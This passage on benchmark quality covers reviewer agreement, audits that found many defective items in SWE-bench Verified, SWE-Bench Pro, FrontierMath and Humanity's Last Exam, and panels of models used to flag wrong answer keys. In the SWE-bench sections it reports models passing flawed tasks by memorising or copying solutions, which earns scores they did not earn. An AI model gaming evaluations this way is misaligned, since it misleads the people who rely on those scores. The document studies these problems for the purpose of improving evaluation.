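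Measuring agreement before reviewers discuss their answers is good practice, but the figures don't cover any wording that builders later change. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAMBIG*, report agreement of 92% and 96% before they settled disputes, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.92. Mao and colleagues had their reviewers recheck revised tasks jointly, so there is no independent agreement figure for the new versions.

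Two careful reviewers can both accept a defective item. Makovska and colleagues revised 284 of their sentence sets after feedback from annotators. First-round reviewers had flagged only 223 sets, so they had raised no objection to at least 61 of the revised ones, even though nearly all sets had at least two reviewers.

### What a benchmark paper should report

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends that dataset papers describe their annotators, the size of any subset they checked, agreement, the handling of disputes and error rates. James adds that agreement figures need confidence intervals. For a benchmark that relies on second reviewers, a useful report would include:

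- who the reviewers were, whether they had written any items, and what they saw before deciding
- how many items each of them checked, and how the builders chose any sample
- how many items both reviewers flagged, how many each flagged alone, and how many neither flagged
- agreement before discussion on all candidates, with any figure for the retained items given separately
- how many flags proved correct, and how the builders settled disputes
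- the share of planted defects that reviewers found, and the error rate when new reviewers checked the final items

Readers can calculate any agreement coefficient they prefer from the counts of flagged items. They also need these counts to estimate the number of missed items by capture-recapture, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out. From Mao and colleagues' agreement and kappa, readers can work out that both reviewers rejected about 26 tasks and that only one reviewer rejected each of another 25, but not how those 25 were split between the two. Depending on the split, the estimated number of unsuitable tasks ranges from 51, which would mean the reviewers missed none, to 57. *TWIST* avoids this problem by publishing both annotators' answers and the decision on each dispute.

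## What audits found in benchmarks that had passed expert review

Agreement figures do not reveal defects that every reviewer missed, but a later audit can find some of them. Between July 2025 and September 2026, auditors re-examined several of the best-known benchmarks, most of which experts had written or checked before release. They judged between about a sixth and three-fifths of the items defective, although they used different samples and definitions of a defect.

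### SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, a model has to repair a bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects. It gets the original bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. The repair is graded by a set of tests from the project. Some fail until the bug is fixed, and others check that the repair has not broken anything else. The model has to pass all the tests without seeing them.

In 2024, OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three working independently on each. The 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified. The review was meant to remove the kinds of defect that auditors later found, such as tests that accept only one way of fixing a bug and reports that leave out something the tests require.

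OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the issues they flagged. The reviewers judged at least 59.4% of the problems (82) so flawed that they were extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or person to solve. In 49 problems, the tests required specific implementation details. In 26, they checked for features that the problem description did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

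One report is a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The project's own repair added a function called "get_annotation", and the tests import it by name, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. A reviewer who reads the tests beside the project's repair will see the name in both places and may not notice that it is missing from the report. In another problem, the project's repair fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three although the report describes only one.

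The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, but the true share is probably higher because the audit left out the other 362 problems, some of which may have tests that let a wrong repair pass. The 59.4% rate does not apply to all 500 problems, because the auditors chose problems that a strong model often failed.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score, which had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, would then be close to the limit. However, some models passed flawed problems because they had memorized them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a parameter, "edit_only", that is not explicitly requested in the report. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. In further tests,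 every frontier model reproduced the original repair or exact wording for at least some tasks. Flawed problems can therefore raise a model's score if the answers were in its training data.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro

The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro also come from the history of software projects, but they are longer and more realistic. OpenAI recommended it mainly because models seemed to have memorised less of it, and audited the tasks only afterwards. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

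In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), an automated filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and examined the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This group judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before using the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

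The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that is broken by a single character, because its instruction specifies one space and the hidden test requires two.

The two groups agreed less on what kind of fault each task had. Their categories overlapped in 74% of the cases the agents had flagged. OpenAI also changed its own labels between the audits. It called tests that check for features the instruction doesn't mention "wide tests" in February and "underspecified prompts" by July, which moved the fault from the grader to the instruction.

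Both groups saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any of the 286 tasks. The filter may have been very accurate, or people who expect to find a fault may tend to find one. Including some unflagged tasks would have helped to separate these explanations, and would have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed.

A model can pass a broken task. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound by the first group's count and 482 by the engineers'. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers were right. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents in 4.1% (about 30), so lenient tests probably do not account for all the passes. Models may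 have passed others by copying. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models took the solution from the project's own history.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, so correct grading depends almost entirely on whether the answer key is right.

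In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 of the original 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed, leaving 338. These changes affected 42% of the original problems, with similar rates in the hardest tier (19 of 50) and the rest (128 of 300).

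The final count is higher than the roughly 117 problems flagged in May, so the later stages of the review must have found at least 30 more, all of which the first round of vetting had missed. ValueTheMarkets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*, a brief news report, puts earlier estimates of the error rate at 7% to 10%, which would be too low by a factor of at least four.

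Long problems are hard to vet because the only sure way to check the answer key is to solve the problem again. In an hour, a mathematician can judge whether a question makes sense and whether the written solution looks right, but can easily miss a small slip in a long calculation. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's guide to the revision, describes the errors as small but critical and reports that all models' scores rose after the corrections.

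### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions on many subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that in the original review, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI tools to compare the chemistry and biology answers with published literature. It concluded that about 29% were incorrect or misleading. This standard is open to dispute, because a misleading answer is not necessarily wrong, and an answer that conflicts with a published paper may still be correct if the paper is out of date or other papers contradict it. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

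*HLE-Verified*, from Alibaba and its Qwen model team, covers the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the reference reasoning, and several models attempted the question eight times to show where they disagreed with the key. Alibaba's own experts then accepted 668 questions (27%) without changes. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable, and the in-house experts chose or combined these to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are marked as uncertain.

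Judging by the published scores, roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that the revisers thought could affect the score. The 73% figure also includes uncertain questions, which may be sound, and questions where only the reference reasoning changed, which plays no part in scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the text-only questions whose problem or answer changed, and 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If the whole gain came from those changed questions, they make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the text-only set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

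*HLE-Verified* also provides some indirect support for FutureHouse's figure. Among the biology and medicine questions that it did not accept at first, 38.2% had an invalid key. If 27% of all biology and medicine questions passed the first stage, as in the exam overall, then 28% of the keys in these subjects were invalid.

The gain of about 38 points is harder to interpret. Models' answers helped identify suspect questions, and models also suggested repairs. If this moved some keys towards the models' answers, scores would rise whether or not the new keys were better. Experts made the final decisions, but some of those are debatable. One example is a question about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question is what share of words the target accepts if both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because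 the two steps use hardware routines that round numbers differently. The revised key is exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has measured the rate could defend the original.

### Six physics benchmarks

In their physics audit of September 2026, Ansari and colleagues examined 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on four benchmarks. They attributed 143 failures to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. On HLE's physics questions, they attributed 86 of 98 failures to the benchmark. By that count, 43% of the 202 text-only physics questions were defective, even if every question the model passed was sound.

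Some of these defects need no expertise to spot. One item asks for an electron's time of flight and offers three options, but gives neither a distance nor a speed. Another, about the angles between stars, asks for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be either, but the answer key gives −√2 instead of the correct 2 − √2.

For two more benchmarks, the experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, which gives a fairer estimate of the defect rate. They found defects in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of the 56 they examined from CritPt, a set of research-level problems. Experts had written both benchmarks. According to Ansari and colleagues, Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problems.

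GPT-5.6-Sol's scores rose sharply on all six benchmarks, but the reasons differ:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | 47.3% of 202 | 78.7% of 116 | Removal of defective questions |
| PHYBench | 26.5% of 100 | 90.2% of 87 | A new grader |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% of 50 | 87.2% of 49 | Repairs to 29 questions |
| CritPt | 32.3% of 70 | 87.5% of 54 | A new grader and new reference answers |

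The model averaged about 96 correct answers on HLE physics before the audit and about 91 after it, so its score rose only because the total number of questions fell. Removing 86 failed questions would have raised the score by about as much even if they had all been sound, so the increase is not independent evidence that they were defective.

The CMT-Benchmark result is stronger evidence than the CritPt result that repairing questions raises scores. The average number of correct answers rose from about 31 to 43 with the same grader and only one question dropped. The main doubt is whether adding a missing assumption also gave the model a hint. On CritPt, the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 questions before anyone repaired them. The official answers are private, so the experts had derived their own. Most of the increase on CritPt must therefore come from the different answers, grader and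 selection of questions, not the repairs.

Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and chose different labels for 56 (29%), which a third person then settled. In 34 of these disputes, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so neither thought the model was at fault. The other 22 involved a possible model error. Even if the third reviewer had blamed the model in all 22, model errors would account for at most 34 of the 250 failures (14%).

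This calculation does not cover errors that both reviewers made, and there are reasons to expect some. The reviewers, who were PhD students, saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, either of which could have influenced them. They also had to choose "benchmark error" whenever the question or key was defective, even if the model's physics was also wrong. So the audit shows that 143 questions were poor tests, without showing that the model understood them.

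### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

Expert audits are slow and usually cover benchmarks that people already suspect. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The benchmarks came from recent model releases and a leading machine-learning conference, and had passed different checks before release.

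The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, reads each task's instruction, files, answer key and grader. It looks for faults in the instruction, the computing environment and the evaluation. For each fault, it cites the file that contains it and rates the severity. A "major" issue makes the task unsolvable, while an expert could work around a "minor" one. The agent reported major issues in 25.7% of tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. Major issues were more common in safety (42.2%) and medical (41.5%) benchmarks than in coding (14.1%) and mathematics (13.2%) benchmarks.

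Wang and colleagues tested the method by comparing its findings with three lists of defects that other people had compiled. One list came from the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, who had proposed their own repairs. The other two covered scientific benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Known defects | Found (recall) | Findings that match a known defect (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
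| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| BixBench | 24 | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 83.3% | 40.7% |

The precision figures are minimums because the lists are incomplete. When Wang and colleagues checked 11 findings missing from the Terminal-Bench list, eight were fully correct.

False alarms raise the estimated defect rate and missed defects lower it, so the two errors partly cancel out. Multiplying the flagged share by precision and dividing by recall corrects for both. This changes the flagged share of 25.7% to about 22% with the Terminal-Bench figures, or about 13% with the ScienceAgentBench figures. These estimates are rough because precision and recall here describe individual findings, not whole tasks. The tests also used an older model, and on Terminal-Bench the agent could read records of actual runs, which it could not do in the large audit.

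A reviewer who reads a task without solving it will probably miss many wrong answer keys. This may be why the agent found major issues in only 13.2% of mathematics tasks, while Epoch AI's more thorough review found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems.

The main advantage of these audit tools is cost. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) introduced a similar tool that audits 50 complex biology tasks for under $15. The tool found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors confirmed, and it caught defects that earlier human reviewers had missed. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the tasks that Wang and colleagues flagged raised models' average performance by 9.9%.

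### Why defects matter more as models improve

A benchmark can become less useful even if none of its items change. Suppose that a share d of the items is defective and that models always fail them. If a model's accuracy on the sound items is p, it fails (1 − d)(1 − p) of the benchmark through its own mistakes. The share of its failures that defects cause is then:

d / [d + (1 − d)(1 − p)]

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 calendar items, 50 of them defective. An assistant that gets half of the sound items right fails 475 of those and all 50 defective ones, so defects cause about 10% of its failures. A later assistant that gets 99% of the sound items right fails about 10 of those and the same 50 defective ones, so defects cause about 84% of its failures. The table shows this share for the same defect rate and for two others close to the estimates for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

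| Accuracy on sound items | 5% defective | 16% defective | 30% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 28% | 46% |
| 80% | 21% | 49% | 68% |
| 90% | 34% | 66% | 81% |
| 95% | 51% | 79% | 90% |
| 99% | 84% | 95% | 98% |

A defect rate that hardly mattered when a benchmark was new can dominate the results a year or two later. If 5% of items are defective, a model that is 95% accurate on the sound items scores about 90%, so its apparent failure rate is about 10%, twice the true rate. The original reviewers may have applied a standard that was adequate for the models of the time.

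The formula also explains why auditors who start from a strong model's failures find so many defects. They measure the defect rate among those failures, which can be far higher than the rate for the whole benchmark.

The results for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro suggest that models sometimes pass defective items, contrary to the earlier assumption. If models pass a share a of the defective items, d(1 − a) replaces d in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator. On SWE-bench Verified, d is 16.4%. If the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are all among the 82 flawed ones, a is 38%. For a model with 90% accuracy on the sound problems, the share of failures that defects cause then falls from 66% to 55%. The passes on defective items also count as successes, which the model may not have earned.

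### Auditors' errors and interests

The audits cannot rank these benchmarks by quality, because the auditors examined different kinds of sample:

| Benchmark | Items examined | Judged defective | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, often failed by o3 | 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, flagged by a filter | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 | 42% |
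| HLE physics | 98 of 202, failed by GPT-5.6-Sol | 86 | at least 43% |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | 60% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | at least 30% |

These rates are all well above the 3.5% to 8% estimated for GPQA Diamond, whose builders had experts answer the questions blind. That fits the idea that answering questions blind catches more errors than reading them does. But GPQA's questions are also easier and multiple-choice, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the review method.

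Seeing the answer key or a model's answer can sway auditors, as it can the first reviewers. An auditor who searches hard enough can find an unstated assumption in almost any question, though experts in the field may consider it obvious. Few of these audits included questions known to be sound, which would have shown how often the auditors flagged questions wrongly.

Auditors who look only at models' failures, as in the WebArena reviews, miss items that reward wrong answers, so their corrections nearly always raise scores. The full reviews of CMT-Benchmark and CritPt avoid this problem when they check both questions and answer keys. OpenAI's second audit reduces it because it also filtered for tests that were too lenient.

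Several auditors had an interest in the result. OpenAI and Alibaba develop models, and a finding that benchmarks are broken makes those models look better. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Only 12 of FrontierMath's problems are public, so outsiders cannot check most of the corrections. Jump Trading supported the physics audit with a gift and employs some of its authors, but has no obvious stake in the scores.

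Much of the evidence nevertheless went against the auditors' interests. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, so both audits exposed its own mistakes, and the first also reported that an OpenAI model had memorised answers. Epoch AI corrected its own benchmark. Readers can also check the clearest examples themselves, for instance by comparing the bug report with the test that imports "get_annotation". Outsiders cannot easily verify the exact percentage, because it depends on hundreds of less obvious judgments.

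Epoch AI has since started a project called Benchmark Reviews to audit other groups' benchmarks. Stewart (2026) announced it in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. The project gives builders an outside check, although Epoch AI also publishes its own benchmarks.

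## What disagreement between strong models says about an item

Expert audits are slow and expensive, so many builders first look for suspect items by giving each item to a panel of strong models and comparing the answers with one another and with the key. This relies on the third premise behind the steps, that strong models disagree on any bad item a reader has missed. Disagreement can take several forms, and some are much better evidence of a defect than others.

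### Three patterns

Suppose a multiple-choice item has four options, A to D, and the key is B.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| United against the key | Five models answer C, C, C, C, C |
| Split among models | Five models answer B, C, B, A, C |
| Variation between runs | One model, asked five times, answers B, B, C, B, B |

If all five models give the same answer and it differs from the key, either the key is wrong or the models have all made the same mistake. If the models disagree with each other, at least one is wrong or the item has more than one defensible answer. This is weaker evidence of a flawed item, because models also make mistakes on good items. A model can also answer differently from one run to the next, because it usually chooses its words partly at random.

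A benchmark builder who runs each model only once can't tell real disagreement between models from variation between runs. If each of five models answers 5% of sound items wrong at random, at least one will be wrong on about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵), and those items will look disputed. Running each model several times and taking its most common answer removes most of this noise.

Even the best models are inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right on 96–98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a prompt. Small, independent errors could account for most of this drop, since a model that succeeds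 97% of the time will succeed four times in a row only 89% of the time.

### Why wrong keys and bad wording should look different

Vendrow and colleagues gave a reason to treat the first two patterns differently. If a question is clear but its key is wrong, strong models should find the correct answer and disagree with the key. If the question is badly written, each model has to guess what it means, so the models should disagree among themselves. A builder could then use the pattern to decide whether to repair the key or the wording.

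Their own method did not depend on this distinction. They took questions from fifteen older benchmarks, using random subsets of the larger ones, and gave each question to several leading models. They inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong, removing badly written questions and correcting wrong answer keys.

| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Key corrected | Share with a defect |
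|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 2.5% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 9% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 10% |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 15% |
| Three reading-comprehension sets | 750 | 193 | 16 | 28% |

In the fifteenth benchmark, which asks about photographs, they removed 352 of 600 questions and rewrote the keys to the rest in a new format. In the other fourteen, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions for bad wording and corrected only 26 keys. Bad wording was about 12 times as common as a wrong key in those fourteen, so a filter that flags only questions where the models agree on an answer different from the key would target the less common problem.

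Much of the bad wording was in the reading-comprehension sets, where many questions were too open-ended for anyone to list every acceptable answer. Others made little sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A worker had changed "is" to "isn't" in an older question to test whether models notice that a passage contains no answer.

Vendrow and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds, because the method misses any defective question on which every model matches the key. Their results suggest that individual models often match the key on such questions. On GSM8K, SVAMP, TabFact and the photograph questions, the share of defective questions was higher than leading models' reported error rates, so a typical model must have matched the key on some of them. Using several models catches some of these questions, but it can't show how many all the models matched.

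The pattern of models' answers is also a less reliable sign of what is wrong with an item than the reasoning suggests. Every model might read an ambiguous question one way when its writer meant the other, so they would all disagree with the key even though the fault is in the wording. A wrong key can also split the models' answers if some models make mistakes or have memorised the key.

### Models united against the key

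MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, provides some of the best evidence on this pattern because experts have separately checked many of its answer keys. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts review 100 random questions from each subject to create MMLU-Redux. The experts checked, in order, whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the key. They also traced questions to their original sources where possible.

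More than 9% of the sampled questions had an error. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is defective, after allowing for the different sizes of the subjects. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of questions and a wrong answer key in 33%. In five subjects with many errors, three annotators judged whether each question had an error, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.64 to 1.

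EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Reviewers resolved 63 of these disputes and found the key wrong in every one. The models' answer was correct in 61 of them. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer.

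One question is about how importing an entertainment system made in China affects the American economy. According to the answer key, both net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

The precision of this filter was therefore at least 91% (63 of 69), even if all six unresolved keys are correct. Reviewers who know that 12 models reject a key may be inclined to side with the models. This is less of a concern for 34 of the 63 keys, which MMLU-Redux had already identified as wrong. (The corrected keys have been public since 2024, so some models may have learned them in training.)

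Recall was much lower. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys in the set, and all 12 models agreed on the same answer against the wrong key in only those 34 cases (40%). So most wrong keys did not produce the pattern expected from Vendrow and colleagues' reasoning, at least when all 12 models had to agree.

That standard becomes harder to meet as the panel grows. If 12 models each had a 93% chance of finding the correct answer and their errors were independent, all 12 would find it only 42% of the time. Requiring only 10 to agree would raise this to about 95% but would also flag more sound items. Memorisation can also break unanimity. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that some models matched the key at least as often on defective questions as on sound ones, possibly because they had learned the wrong keys.

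The unanimity check also found 29 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had not corrected. If MMLU-Redux's experts examined all 5,406 questions, the capture-recapture formula described earlier gives about 158 wrong keys in total (85 × 63 / 34). The two methods together found 114, so about 44 were missed by both. The true number is probably higher, because both methods are more likely to find obvious errors.

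When every model is marked wrong on a question, the question seems more likely to be flawed if nearly all of them chose the same answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looks at 160 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. Each question has ten options. If the models had chosen among the wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. But most of the 160 questions had a correct key and only one correct option.

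A smaller check had a similar result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, started with 73 multiple-choice exam questions and reviewed those that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys. The others were hard, needed an image, or referred to another question that the models could not see.

### Models split among themselves

Even good models often disagree. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that pairs of models with accuracy above 60% gave different answers on 16–38% of questions in MMLU-Pro and 17–32% in GPQA.

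Defective items can explain only some of this disagreement. Suppose 6.5% of MMLU-Pro's items are defective, the estimate for MMLU. The two models that disagreed least gave different answers on 16% of items. Even if they had disagreed on every defective item, about 60% of their disagreements would have been on sound ones. For other pairs, the share would be higher.

The strongest current models should disagree less often than weaker ones. When two models give different answers to an item, at most one can match the answer key, so the share of items on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models with 70% accuracy could disagree on up to 60% of items, but two with 95% accuracy could disagree on at most 10%. If better models still disagree on defective items, those items will make up a growing share of the remaining disagreements.

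Yang and Wang used fixed prompts and settings that remove random variation between runs, so they conclude that the differences between models are systematic. But a model can give the same answer every time and still be almost evenly split between two options. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give an example in which one model assigns two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another assigns them 51% and 49%. Under Yang and Wang's settings, these models would always give opposite answers, even though they hardly differ. A builder who can see the probabilities, or who runs each model several times with random variation allowed, can give such disagreements less weight.

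### The two patterns compared

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, examined both patterns in one set of 3,076 medical questions. They gave the questions to 12 models. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the answer keys for the questions that were difficult for those models, looking for keys that were wrong, outdated or ambiguous. The table compares the results with those of the two studies of near-unanimous answers.

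| Source | Pattern | Items | Judged defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes | All 12 models chose the same non-key answer | 69 | 63, with 6 unresolved |
| *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* | At least 36 of 37 models chose the same non-key answer | 7 | 6 |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | All 12 models were wrong | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | The four leading models split | 445 | 60 (13%) |

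In the medical study, a reviewer would have to read about seven split questions to find one defect, compared with fewer than two of the questions that all the models missed. But the two groups contained almost the same number of defects. A builder who ignored splits would miss nearly half of the defects that this audit found, while one who deleted every split question would lose 385 that the audit did not fault. (A later section covers what such deletions do to scores.)

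On 94 of the 107 questions that all 12 models missed, at least eight models chose the same option instead of the one marked correct. Nananukul and Kejriwal found three common causes. Some options contained typing errors, such as "All buccal cusp are fo same size" in a question about a tooth. In other cases, the most natural reading of the question pointed to the models' answer. The third cause was in PubMedQA, where the answer is "yes", "no" or "maybe", and a study's qualified finding could reasonably count as "yes" or "maybe".

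Models may all disagree with a key for reasons other than an error in the key. A garbled option is a fault in the wording, and the PubMedQA cases may be legitimate disagreements about how to apply a label. A builder who replaced each key with the models' answer would sometimes make the wrong repair.

The audit's main weakness is that no clinician judged these questions. A model auditor can make the same mistakes as the panel, and it would then mark a correct answer key as wrong when all 12 models had missed it. The figure of 65 could therefore be too high.

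### Whether models make independent mistakes

Twelve models that reject an item's answer key provide 12 independent pieces of evidence against it only if they tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In another collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

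Choosing models from different companies reduces this overlap only a little. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often in the first collection and 7 points more often in the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Errors may therefore be less independent in a panel of the strongest models than in a panel of models with mixed accuracy.

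Goel and colleagues similarly found that agreement beyond chance rises as models become more capable. Their measure works like Cohen's kappa but bases chance agreement on the models' accuracy. For example, two independent models with 90% accuracy on four-option questions would both be right on 81% of them and both be wrong on 1%. They would choose the same wrong answer on a third of that 1%, so they would agree on about 81.3% in total. If two models with that accuracy agreed on 90%, the measure would be (0.900 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46.

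They also had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Each gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, and this held after adjusting for the accuracy of the graded models. This supports the concern that Claude Opus 5.5 may have sided with the panel in the medical audit.

Shared errors also occur in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When the majority contradicts the answer key in such a subject, a single dissenting model may be correct.

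In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong answer keys and measured how often models made the same mistakes. They tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), every model whose answer the software could read chose the same option, which differed from the key. But when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. Shuffling the answers between questions reduced this to 26–27%.

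Degtiarev and colleagues therefore treat the 134 questions as candidates for human review, not confirmed errors. They note that the rate is similar to the error rate in a separate study with new human labels, but this does not show that the same questions are defective. Candidates were most common among questions about what an image shows, reaching 14.4% of those about fine details. Two of the models were small and the third was GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, so all three may have missed the same details.

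A software bug can also hide cases where all the models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key. An earlier version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program inserted the key into some of the models' answers, so it found 12 such cases instead of 134.

All these measures can overstate shared error, because they count an answer as wrong whenever it differs from the key. If the key is wrong, two models that both find the correct answer appear to share a mistake. Suppose two strong models both differ from the key on 5% of items. On 2 of those 5 percentage points, the key is wrong and both models are right. On the other 3, their answers match by chance a third of the time. They will then seem to share (2 + 1)/5, or 60%, of their errors, although their real errors are independent.

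Wrong keys probably explain part of the rise in similarity among the most accurate models, because they cause a larger share of those models' apparent errors. They explain less of the similarity among weaker models. If two models each differ from the key on 22% of items, the same 2 percentage points of wrong keys would produce an agreement rate of only 39%. Kim and colleagues' first collection included many weaker models, and its average agreement rate was 60%, which suggests that models do share mistakes.

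### How shared mistakes weaken a unanimous answer

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged item has a wrong key. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 four-option items, of which 30 have wrong keys. Five models screen them, and each finds the correct answer to 90% of items.

If the models' errors are independent, all five will find the correct answer on 0.9⁵, or 59%, of items. They should therefore flag about 18 of the 30 wrong keys by agreeing on a different answer. They would flag a sound item only if all five chose the same one of its three wrong options, which has a probability of 0.1⁵ × (1/3)⁴, or about 1 in 8 million. Nearly every flagged item would therefore have a wrong key.

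Now suppose that a share s of the sound items leads all five models to the same wrong answer, perhaps because of a common misconception in their training data. The panel will flag 970s sound items. If it still flags 18 wrong keys, the probability that a flagged item has a wrong key is:

18 / (18 + 970s)

| Sound items with a mistake all five share (s) | Sound items flagged | Probability that a flagged key is wrong |
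|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 79% |
| 1% | 10 | 65% |
| 2% | 19 | 48% |
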